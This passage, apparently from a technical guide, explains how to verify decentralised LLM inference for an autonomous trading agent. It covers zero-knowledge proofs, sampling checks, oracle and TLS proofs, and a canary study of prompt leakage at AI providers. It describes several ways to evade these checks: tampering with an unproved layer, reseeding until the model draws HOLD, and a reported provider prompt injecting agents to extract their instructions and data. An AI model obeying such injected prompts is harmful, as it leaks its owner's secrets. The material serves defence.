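The equations hold modulo a large prime, so numbers start again from zero when they reach it, like hours on a clock. *Sable* uses the prime 2,130,706,433. A dishonest operator could exploit this, because an equation that is false for ordinary numbers may be true modulo a prime. *Sable* prevents this by keeping every total well below the prime. Even a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers reaches about a quarter of it.

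### A sumcheck with four terms

The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, proves that a long sum has a certain total without making the verifier add it up. Suppose the model stores logits in tenths, so that SELL's logit of 2 is the whole number 20, and that it comes from four activations and four weights:

```
activations   1  2  2  3
weights       1  2  3  3
total         1×1 + 2×2 + 2×3 + 3×3 = 20
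```

We can number the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits X and Y. The formula A = 1 + X + Y gives the right activation at each position, and B = 1 + 2X + Y − XY gives the right weight. The operator claims that the sum of A × B over the four positions is 20.

1. The operator adds up the terms for Y = 0 and Y = 1 but leaves X open. It sends the result, g(X) = 5 + 7X + 3X².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 15 = 20. It then picks a random value for X, say 2, and calculates g(2) = 31.
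3. The operator sets X to 2, leaves Y open and sends h(Y) = 15 + 2Y − Y².
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 16 = 31. It picks Y = 3 and calculates h(3) = 12.
5. One multiplication is left to check. At X = 2 and Y = 3, A is 6 and B is 2, and their product is indeed 12.

Now suppose the operator wants the answer to be HOLD, whose logit is 10, and so claims that SELL's total is 9. It has to send a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 9, such as 5 + 7X − 8X². At X = 2 this gives −13, while the true value is 31, so the operator has to defend −13 in the next round with another false polynomial. The last multiplication won't match the operator's claim unless a random challenge lands on a point where a false polynomial has the same value as the true one.

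Each round gives the operator at most two such lucky values. A sum of 5,120 terms, the width of the model Qwen2.5-32B, takes 13 rounds, so the operator's chance of hitting one is at most 26 divided by the number of possible challenges. With 2.1 billion challenges, the chance would be about one in 82 million, which is too high when a computer can keep retrying. *Sable* therefore draws its sumcheck challenges from a larger number system with about 2^124 elements.

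The verifier can check a whole matrix product with one sumcheck by using random combinations of rows and columns, which saves the most work when the matrices are large. For 4,096 tokens, one of the larger products in Qwen2.5-32B takes about 580 billion multiplications, while the verifier reads 13 short polynomials in the sumcheck.

In practice the operator produces each challenge itself by hashing everything it has written so far, so the two sides don't exchange messages. If the operator changes a polynomial to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too. The result is a file that anybody can check.

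The values 6 and 2 in the last step still need proof. The 6 depends on the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the proof for that previous layer has to establish the 6. The proof works backwards this way from the answer to the prompt, which the verifier knows. The 2 depends on the weights.

### Lookup tables for everything else

Some of a model's steps aren't sums of products. Turning logits into probabilities, for example, requires exponentials, which are awkward to write as equations in whole numbers. For these steps, proof systems use a fixed table that lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the operator proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

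*Sable* does this with a method called LogUp. The operator first combines each input and output into a single number. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the model looked up 1, 1 and 3. The operator commits to the counts, which are 2, 0 and 1, and only then learns a random number Z. The verifier's test is whether these two sums agree:

```
1/(Z−1) + 1/(Z−1) + 1/(Z−3)  =  2/(Z−1) + 0/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−3)
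```

At Z = 5 both sides equal 1. If the operator had replaced 3 with 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would be 1.5. The operator could invent counts that make the sums agree at Z = 5, but it has to choose them before it knows Z.

A 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B requires 108 billion lookups. The prime is only about 2.1 billion, and that many copies of a forbidden value would add up to zero. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each smaller than the prime.

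The same tools can also prove that the final random choice of token was made correctly. *Sable* gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and looks up the other tokens' weights in a table. With the trading agent's logits, SELL, HOLD and BUY get 4,096, 1,507 and 554, or 6,157 in total. The seed fixes the draw, which was 0.31 in the earlier example. That becomes 1,908 on this scale, which falls in SELL's range of 0 to 4,095. HOLD would need a number from 4,096 to 5,602, and redrawing always gives 1,908, so the operator can't prove HOLD for that request.

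### Tying the weights to the commitment

The verifier still has to know that B is 2 for the committed weights. An ordinary Merkle tree doesn't help much, because B at a random point depends on every weight, so the operator would have to open them all.

The operator can solve this by encoding the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them. A Reed–Solomon code treats a list of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at, say, twice as many points as there are weights. Changing a single weight then changes more than half of the stored values. The operator builds the Merkle tree over these values and publishes the root.

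To prove B, the operator repeatedly folds the stretched list in half, using the verifier's challenges, until one number remains, which is the value of B. The verifier opens random positions to confirm that the operator folded correctly. *Sable* opens each column of weights at 153 places.

Each of these openings reveals a little about the weights. *Sable* estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model, so its method is suitable only for open-weight models. FlashProve uses a commitment that hides the weights, but the provider has to commit again after at most 688,127 batches of requests.

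As the Hollow-LLM attack showed, a valid proof over closed weights still doesn't establish that the committed model has the advertised size.

### What a proof costs

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proving takes so much longer than running a model. GPUs are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and there are far more of these than weights. The operator must encode and hash these values, and much of this data doesn't fit in the GPU's memory.

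In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. zkGPT, published in 2025, took 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server, but for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. FlashProve, from November 2026, is about 54 times faster than zkLLM per weight used and per token, according to *Sable*'s figures, although part of that gain comes from a newer GPU.

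Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion. According to Constantin, one earlier system also proved this model's outputs, but needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100.

The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The one-time commitment to a model's weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model with vLLM, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Song describes the baseline as prefill, which takes less GPU time than generating the same tokens, so the ratio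 should be lower for long answers.

The cost of one request depends heavily on batching. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests, or about 9.3 GPU seconds each. A single request runs at 17.41 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take 59 seconds. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, which is the price *Sable* quotes for a different GPU, the results are:

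| | GPU seconds per request | Cost per request | Cost per year for an hourly agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 24 | 9.3 | 0.65 cents | $57 |
| One request alone | 59 | 4.1 cents | $358 |

An H100 may cost more, but even at four times the price, a proof for one $200,000 decision would cost less than 17 cents. But proving every hourly decision costs the agent with a $50,000 position $358 a year, or 0.7% of the money it manages, a noticeable fee when most of its decisions are to hold.

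The delay may matter more than the cost. Proving and checking one request on its own takes about 76 seconds, and a request in a full batch waits nearly four minutes. Both are far shorter than a seven-day challenge period, but too slow for an agent that competes on speed.

The prover also needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory and about 290 GB of RAM, which few home computers have. But if the model is open, the node doesn't have to make the proof itself. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the answer can make it afterwards, including a company that rents out suitable servers.

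### What a FlashProve proof covers

*Sable*, which comes from a competing project, says that a FlashProve proof checks one token by default, the one the model considers most likely after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if an operator cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. News reports describe the guarantee more broadly, saying that FlashProve proves the committed model produced the reply.

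These gaps are serious for a long written answer but matter much less for the trading agent, whose answer is a single token. If its owner sets the temperature to zero, SELL is the only valid answer in the earlier example, and a default proof covers the whole decision. At a temperature of 1, the operator could legitimately return HOLD on some draws, and the proof wouldn't show whether the operator had drawn the token honestly.

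The context limit is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, while the agent's specification allowed 8,192. The agent's owner would have to limit each request to a price, the balances and a few headlines.

The software is another possible weakness. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

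A mistake in the prover is less dangerous for the agent than one in the verifier. Soundness has to hold against any prover, including one the operator wrote to cheat, so a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. It could leak the weights, however. A faulty verifier could accept a forged proof, so running both verifiers makes sense for a large payment.

### FlashProve's alternatives

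*Sable* makes the opposite choices in several respects:

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 32 billion weights, all used for every token |
| Longest context tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
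| Part of the answer covered | One token by default | Every token, the sampling and the stopping rule |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |

A *Sable* proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents, and one for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, or about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version.

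Its proof also reveals some of the model's internal values for the prompt. The client has to see every token the model read, including any system prompt, and the verifier rejects the proof if any are hidden. This suits a trading agent whose instructions are public, but not an operator that wants to keep its prompt secret.

For the trading agent with an open model, *Sable* is in theory the better match, because it covers sampling and handles the full 8,192-token prompt. FlashProve is the better match for a closed model. Both produce proofs too large to submit to a smart contract, so an off-chain computer has to check them.

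DeepProve, another zero-knowledge system, also covers whole generated sequences but has been tried only on much smaller models. Xia and colleagues list speeds of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. They report checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds but give no proof size or maximum context. Because the system is zero-knowledge, an operator can keep the weights secret. Models of this size are probably too weak to manage $50,000, but they might be able to sort headlines into good and bad news.

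The company Attestable announced a faster system on 11 August 2026 and reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results and limits the context to 16,000 tokens. The speed is plausible because it works out to about 0.6 trillionths of a second per weight per token, close to the figures for FlashProve and *Sable*.

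### The proved model is not quite the usual one

Almost every server runs models in floating-point arithmetic, but these systems prove the output of a whole-number version. Song considers this a fundamental flaw. Suppose SELL and HOLD are nearly tied, and an honest node running the usual model gets SELL while the whole-number version gives HOLD. The node can't prove its answer, and the agent can't distinguish it from a dishonest node.

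Such differences are common. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the 16-bit original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's version disagrees with its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In ordinary prose, several words often fit almost equally well, so disagreements should be rarer for a trading agent with a clear preference. But an operator would find close decisions the easiest to influence.

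Song also points out that failed proofs leak information. Whether the two versions agree depends on values inside the model that the provider is supposed to keep secret, so someone who sends enough requests and records which ones fail can learn about those values.

The operator can instead serve the whole-number version itself. The proof then covers exactly what ran, and differences from the original matter only for quality, as with any quantised model. The losses on standard tests are small. *Sable*'s versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The agent's owner should still test the version that will run, since its trading decisions may differ from the original's more than its test scores do.

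This version is slower to serve. *Sable*'s own software takes 1.86 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and write 16, compared with just over a second for 8-bit floating-point software. But whole-number addition gives the same total in any order, so honest machines with different GPUs can get identical results. That would also solve the main problem with rerunning jobs. A network that adopted such a model could check most answers by rerunning them, which takes less computation than a proof, and request a proof only when the two sides disagree.

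The other approach, which Song takes, is to leave the floating-point model unchanged and prove samples of its computation, with some tolerance for rounding.

### Proving samples of a run

In Song's system, the node runs its usual model while small additions to the software record the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. After the answer is complete, a separate program commits to this record, and a hash selects random blocks and generated tokens to check. The proof recalculates each selected block from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if the difference is small enough to be rounding error. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding differences don't build up from layer to layer.

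Honest runs on five models produced no failures in about 1.85 million checks of matrix blocks and 1.96 million checks of other operations. Combined, these results are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.8 per million checks. At that upper rate, a proof that checks 315 pieces could reject one honest answer in 4,000, while Song's target is about one in a million. The case for the lower rate depends on a mathematical argument about how GPUs round, which holds only if the node's software stays within the stated limits.

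Sampling can miss large errors. Song states that, at the default settings, the system may still accept an operator's answers even if just under half of the computation is wrong, or just under half of the generated tokens are replaced, in every one. If at least half is wrong, each random sample has at least an even chance of hitting a bad piece, so the probability that all 105 samples miss is at most one in 2^105. The probability needs to be this small because an operator can try enormous numbers of slightly different proofs in private and submit only the one that passes.

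A stricter limit requires more samples:

| Share of wrong work that must be caught | Samples | Cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The default threshold is stricter than it appears, because most ways of saving a lot of money would exceed it. Using a different model makes every block wrong, and quantising all the matrix multiplications puts at least 68% of that computation outside the limits.

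An operator can still save 34% to 55% of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens by discarding the parts of a long prompt that get the least attention, with differences no larger than those caused by rounding. Recording one more value per step reduces the saving to 19% to 37%. An operator could also set the earlier tokens' internal values to zero above a certain layer. The system doesn't try to prevent this, though Song estimates that it could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong.

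The threshold is a poor fit for an agent that sends money. Suppose a transfer instruction has 60 tokens, of which 25 are the recipient's address. An operator that substitutes its own address changes 42% of the tokens, which is below the threshold. In a one-word answer, a token that breaks the sampling rule is 100% of the answer, which exceeds the threshold. But Song explicitly does not cover an operator that keeps changing its random input to the seed until the model draws HOLD. Setting the temperature to zero would prevent this.

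The system also isn't cheap yet. Proving one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time, or about 31 cents at $2.50 an hour. The proof that this faster version keeps secret data hidden isn't finished. A test on a live model with 30 billion weights took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one part of the protocol and used public weights.

### Cheaper partial checks

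Trace separation is based on the observation that models that behave differently usually also have different internal values. The node commits to all these values in a Merkle tree, then opens a few along random paths from the output back to the input. The verifier checks whether each opened value follows from the ones before it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) tested this on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama-2-7B in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The method cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds.

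A random path is likely to expose a substitute model, because its values differ throughout the network, but it can easily miss a small change. If the operator falsifies one of a layer's 4,096 values, a path that includes one random value per layer has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the false one. By the earlier formula, the deposit needed to deter a $200,000 manipulation would be about $819 million.

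TensorCommitments, a system by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, also commits to a model's internal values, in a form suited to large arrays of numbers. The commitment prevents the operator from changing those values later, but doesn't by itself show that they were correct. Someone has to recheck the layers that matter, and an error in a layer that nobody rechecks can go undetected.

NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the values that pass between layers. If it proves every layer, no layer can be wrong. When that requires too much computation, it prioritizes the layers where errors are expected to affect the answer most.

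Proving only some layers is a sensible way to catch accidental damage or crude attempts to save computation, but an operator can still make targeted changes through a single unproved layer. The operator can run everything honestly up to that layer, replace that layer's output with numbers chosen to produce HOLD, and run the remaining layers honestly. The proofs of the other layers would all be valid. The same attack works against any scheme in which the operator knows in advance which layers will be skipped. If a random draw selects the layers to prove after the operator has committed to its values, the operator risks being caught, but one draw may still miss the altered layer.

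### Cheap answers and large payments

Partial checks are enough to catch an operator that substitutes a model to save money on thousands of answers. A check that detects the substitution only 5% of the time will almost certainly expose it within 100 answers. Trace separation is attractive for this purpose because it is so fast, and Song's system would suit closed models if it cost less to run.

Full proofs can do the same job if the agent demands them only occasionally. The operator can make a proof after delivering the answer, so it needn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. Asking for a 6.4-cent *Sable* proof on one answer in 20 adds about a third of a cent to the average cost of a 2-cent answer. An honest answer can't fail by bad luck as it can in a statistical test, which makes larger deposits practical. But the network has to treat a missing proof as a failure after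 some deadline, so an honest operator can still fail if its machine crashes.

Before making a single large payment, the agent has to check a full proof of the particular answer behind it. With an open model, that proof has to come from *Sable* or a system with the same coverage. With a closed model, FlashProve works if the prompt fits in 1,024 tokens, the answer is a single token and the temperature is zero. Partial methods are not enough, because each could miss a small change that redirects the money.

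Even a full proof can't force the operator to respond. *Sable* notes that a server can always decline to answer, and that even an honest prover has to stop when an input pushes a value outside the permitted range. An operator that wants to block a sale can therefore withhold the proof for SELL and blame a fault. The agent's owner should decide beforehand what the agent does when no proof arrives, such as sending the request to a second node with the same nonce, and should not let it use an unproved answer instead.

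## Checking what happened to the data

Even a full cryptographic proof doesn't verify the data in the prompt. Suppose the trading agent's token sells for $2.50 on most exchanges, but somebody pushes the price down to $1.90 for a minute on the one exchange the agent reads. The agent is instructed to sell below $2. The committed model reads $1.90 and correctly answers SELL, and the proof is valid. If the agent sells its 20,000 tokens at that price, it gets $38,000 for tokens worth $50,000 elsewhere.

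Processing the data correctly requires both integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the right data went in and the model's own answer came out. Confidentiality means that nobody kept, read or passed on the data. The two need different checks because comparing hashes can reveal that data was changed, but not that it was copied.

### Signed prices and oracle networks

The simplest protection for a price is a signature from whoever publishes it. An exchange could sign a short message like this:

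```
token ABC   price 2.50 USD   time 14:00:00   number 88213
```

The agent checks the signature with the exchange's public key, so a router or data supplier can't change the price unnoticed. The signed message has to include the token, currency and time, or somebody could reuse yesterday's price or another token's. The agent's owner still has to trust the exchange, its protection of the signing key, and the market that set the price.

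An oracle is a service that delivers outside data to smart contracts. Oracle networks such as Chainlink depend less on any one publisher, because many nodes report the price and the contract uses the median. Suppose four honest nodes report $2.49, $2.50, $2.51 and $2.52, and three dishonest ones report $1.00. The median is $2.49, the fourth-lowest of the seven reports. If one of the four honest nodes were dishonest and reported $1.00 instead, the median would be $1.00.

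Taking the median of the nodes' reports doesn't help when the honest nodes all read the same manipulated market. In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of the MNGO token on the exchanges that supplied the price feeds of Mango Markets, a lending and trading service. The feeds reported real trades, and the trader withdrew about $110 million against the token's inflated value.

An agent can protect itself by averaging prices over time. A one-minute dip to $1.90 lowers a 30-minute average only to $2.48, although the agent will react more slowly to a real crash. It should also check the age of each price, since many feeds post a new price only after the market has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed.

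### Proving what a website served

Most websites don't sign their pages. They use TLS, which proves the site's identity at the start of a connection and then protects the traffic with keys that both sides share. The machine that fetched a headline holds those keys, so it could write a false page and encrypt it just as the site would have. A saved copy of the connection therefore can't prove to anyone else what the site sent.

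TLSNotary, an open-source project, changes this by splitting the visitor's half of the connection:

1. The machine fetching the page and a second party, the notary, open the connection together. Each holds part of the keys, so neither can forge a message from the site alone.
2. The site replies as usual and needs no new software.
3. The machine commits to the reply, and the notary signs the commitment.
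4. The machine reveals the headline and keeps the rest hidden, including any passwords.

Developers call this family of methods zkTLS. In another version, the connection passes through a proxy that records the encrypted traffic, and the machine uses a zero-knowledge proof to show what part of that traffic contains. A third version fetches the page inside a TEE.

With a split connection, the node operator and the notary can forge any page if they collude, so the agent's owner should choose the notary. With a proxy, the owner has to trust that the proxy reached the real site. All versions prove only what the site served to one visitor at one moment. The headline may still be false or contain a planted instruction.

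### Tool results and the agent's memory

The agent's request can include a Merkle root that commits to its tool results, as in *EigenAI*. The agent's memory needs a similar commitment, because many agents save notes in one hour and read them back in the next. If somebody changes a purchase price in those notes, the model reasons from a false record.

A chain of hashes reveals such changes:

```
m1 = H(salt, "13:00 bought at $2.40")
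m2 = H(m1,   "14:00 HOLD")
```

The agent puts m2 in its next request. If the machine storing the notes changes $2.40 to $3.40, both hashes change. But the machine could return yesterday's complete notes, whose hash was valid at the time. The agent therefore has to keep the latest hash somewhere that machine can't rewrite, such as a smart contract.

The chain doesn't show that a note was true when the agent wrote it. If a deceptive headline led the agent to save a false rule at 13:00, the hashes will protect that false rule from then on.

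### Changes between the agent and the node

TLS protects each connection separately, so a router sees requests and answers in plain text and can alter both. The signed receipts described earlier reveal such changes only if the node signs the prompt it received and the router doesn't have the node's signing key.

McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that one seller of inference added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt and that one router forwarded traffic to a marketplace without disclosing it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but these findings come from Dragos.

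If an agent has a limit of 8,192 tokens, 1,000 added tokens could push out about an eighth of its context. The owner can check for additions by counting the prompt's tokens, allowing for the chat template, and comparing the total with the number billed. A seller could falsify the billed number, but it would then have to pay for the extra tokens itself.

Large companies have also used prompts to request data from agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company said it would stop sending prompts that asked agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company described the prompts as an anti-abuse measure. Encryption between the agent and the provider doesn't protect the data if the agent obeys such a prompt, because the agent itself reveals it.

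### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The best evidence on confidentiality is the canary-token study Moore published for Dragos on 19 November 2026. The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. It planted keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, web links, server names and passwords.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that each use of a secret revealed the model, router and privacy setting involved. To trace the routes its requests took, the team included an image link that revealed the address of any system that fetched it. It also sent slightly faulty requests so that each router would pass back the error message from the next. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes it traced included a system it couldn't identify.

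Attackers were stealing data from at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a setting that tells the provider to delete data after processing couldn't have protected the requests.

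In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero data retention (ZDR) flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker had probably broken into both. The attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create their own users, making tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

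Other people read prompts without breaking into anything. On one inference marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets the request, some sellers offered models at the lowest price and switched on the built-in request log. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand to log in to Dragos's servers as administrator.

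A Chinese AI lab's systems opened secret links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. This also happened when the prompts went through American resellers of the lab's models. Twenty-four days after one request, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

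Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so somebody must still have had a stored copy. An employee investigating Dragos's complaint might have searched for those characters and shared the result. That would explain the chat fairly innocently, but not why the link was still stored after 24 days.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, notes that one large American provider also opened a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

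### OpenRouter's and MiniMax's replies

On 21 November, a day before its public statement, OpenRouter began emailing customers about MiniMax, a Chinese model developer. It told them that somebody had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests finished, according to the Korean news report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026). The pattern was the same whether MiniMax received the requests directly or through AtlasCloud, Novita or StreamLake. With one exception, the same test on those companies' other models found nothing, which points to MiniMax rather than the companies forwarding the requests.

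OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. It is also adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. It will restore an endpoint's ZDR status only after validation. It reports no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

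MiniMax replied on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, which summarises the company's notice, a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and automatically visited some of them, including links from ZDR requests. MiniMax switched the system off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that anyone else had received prompts or answers.

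Two days later, Reuters reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose systems exposed the links. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) adds that after visits to the links stopped on 22 October, Dragos saw attempts to download private code collections mentioned in MiniMax prompts. MiniMax didn't comment on those attempts or the Feishu chat.

The company confirms that it stored part of ZDR requests. Its explanation fits the automatic visits but doesn't account for the later download attempts. Deleting the links was right for customers' privacy, but it makes it harder for an outsider to find out who had read them.

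Other companies' notices describe more ordinary failures. Together AI reported that an AI coding agent had published an access token on GitHub, which let someone download stored samples of customers' prompts. Novita blamed a routing error for sending some requests to MiniMax's official service. StreamLake blamed a scheduling mistake, according to *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), and warned that third parties might have read or kept the contents. Phala's notice was about the server in bypass mode described earlier.

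### What this means for individually run nodes

The marketplace sellers are the closest match to individual node operators. They worked from home, nobody had vetted them, and they could read prompts just by changing a software setting. An operator without a TEE on an ordinary decentralised network can do the same. The study doesn't show how many would, because Dragos didn't publish the proportion of sellers who were dishonest and chose the cheapest offers, whose sellers may not be typical.

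In the breaches, companies with paid staff failed to notice intruders for weeks or months, and a person running one graphics card at home is unlikely to notice one sooner. But an intruder on that person's node gets only the prompts sent to it.

MiniMax's behaviour matters mainly when a node doesn't run the model itself. An operator can advertise a model, forward requests to a cheaper hosted service and keep the difference in price. The prompt then passes through a company the agent's owner didn't choose, and the operator's promise of zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't bind that company.

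### Planting canaries in your own traffic

An unused canary proves nothing. The prompt may have gone unread, somebody may have kept it without looking at it yet, or somebody may have read it and recognised the bait. In the tests OpenRouter described to customers, somebody opened the planted links but never used the planted AWS keys, so an owner who had planted only keys would not have detected the access.

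Using more canaries doesn't fully solve this. If none of 2,000 canaries triggers an alert, the owner can be 95% confident that people use fewer than about 0.15% of them. The owner still can't tell how many of them people read, since an operator can store every prompt without ever using a secret.

Different canaries catch different readers:

| Canary | Who is likely to set it off |
|---|---|
| Unique web link | Automatic scanners and curious people |
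| AWS key to an empty account | Thieves looking for computing power or more secrets |
| Password for a server the owner controls | People trying logins by hand |
| Planned purchase of a rarely traded token | Somebody trading on the agent's plans |

The last one is closest to the trading agent's real risk, but it gives the weakest evidence, because an unrelated buyer could happen to buy at the same time. The owner would need to repeat it many times and compare the results with hours when the agent sent no such plan.

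An owner can set up the test as follows:

1. Create a separate canary for every request. Each should contain a long random string, and the AWS account or server behind it should be empty and record every access.
2. Keep a private table of each canary with the time, node, router, model and privacy settings.
3. Put the canary where a secret might naturally appear, such as in a configuration file or an old log entry. Check on a trusted copy of the model that it doesn't change the trading decision.
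4. Switch off any tool that lets the model open links. Otherwise the agent may trigger the alarm itself.
5. Store some canaries in the agent's own logs without sending them. If one of those goes off, the leak is on the owner's side.
6. Send the same kind of request by several routes, such as directly to the node and through a router, with and without the ZDR flag. A canary identifies the request but not which company on its route leaked it, so the owner has to compare routes.
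7. Watch for at least three months, since one provider in the Dragos study returned after more than two.
8. Treat every use as an incident. Replace any real secret that travelled by the same route, and tell the provider only the first few characters of the canary, as Dragos did.

Real keys and passwords should never be in the prompt. The agent can often leave out its balance too, by asking only whether the market favours selling and working out the amount itself. A thief then learns much less about the agent's position.

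Customers of OpenRouter can set `provider.zdr` to true and change `provider.data_collection` from `allow` to `deny`. These settings are worth using because they control which endpoints receive a request, but they rely on the endpoints' operators keeping their promises. Dragos recommends running the model yourself where possible, otherwise buying directly from the model's provider, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. The cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950, which is 14% of the trading agent's $50,000 position.

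### Software proved not to keep data

A stronger form of ZDR would show that the software can't store a prompt. TEEs provide part of this by identifying the software, but the approved program could still write prompts to a log. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) addresses this gap with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property in every run the proof's model covers.

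Kang's project, Confine, has two designs. One of them, Verity, covers the whole service for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. It proves that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the response is sent through the requesting client's encrypted channel. The first guarantee prevents one customer's data from influencing the next customer's answer, which can happen if a server carelessly reuses the memory where it stores intermediate results while generating text.

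Bastion proves that the compiled version of an existing program, llama2.c, can't create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B, so it doesn't show which weights the operator loaded. Somebody also still has to check the program at the other end of the channel.

The trading agent's owner would check the TEE's certificate against the proved program before sending a prompt. This would rule out the kind of logging that exposed prompts on the marketplace. It wouldn't stop an operator who can physically break the TEE, since the proof assumes the hardware works.

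The software is also far from what most nodes run. Llama2.c is a small educational program. Full serving software such as SGLang could require new proof work with every update. Qwen3-0.6B is probably too weak for the trading decision. For now, an owner who wants a capable model has to rely on ordinary audits of the software inside the TEE. Those audits miss flaws, as the NEAR AI attack showed. Kang's audit of six TEE-based systems found nine recurring kinds of failure, including checks that passed when the model was wrong.

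### Computing on data the node can't read

A node normally has to decrypt data before using it. Homomorphic encryption lets the node calculate directly on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the agent can read. Even if the node keeps everything it receives, it doesn't learn the prompt.

The calculations are very slow. In 2024, the THOR system needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million weights. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about 42 cents. Later systems are faster, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still describes a significant overhead for this approach.

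Multi-party computation splits the data between several servers. Suppose the private number is 12, and all arithmetic starts again from zero at 100. The agent picks a random number, 47, for the first server and sends 65 to the second, because 47 + 65 = 112, which counts as 12. Neither number reveals anything by itself. To multiply by a public weight of 3, the servers work separately:

```
first server    47 × 3 = 141, which counts as 41
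second server   65 × 3 = 195, which counts as 95
agent           41 + 95 = 136, which counts as 36 = 12 × 3
```

Multiplying by public weights is therefore easy. Comparing two numbers or calculating an exponential is harder, because the result depends on both parts, and in most systems the servers have to exchange a lot of data.

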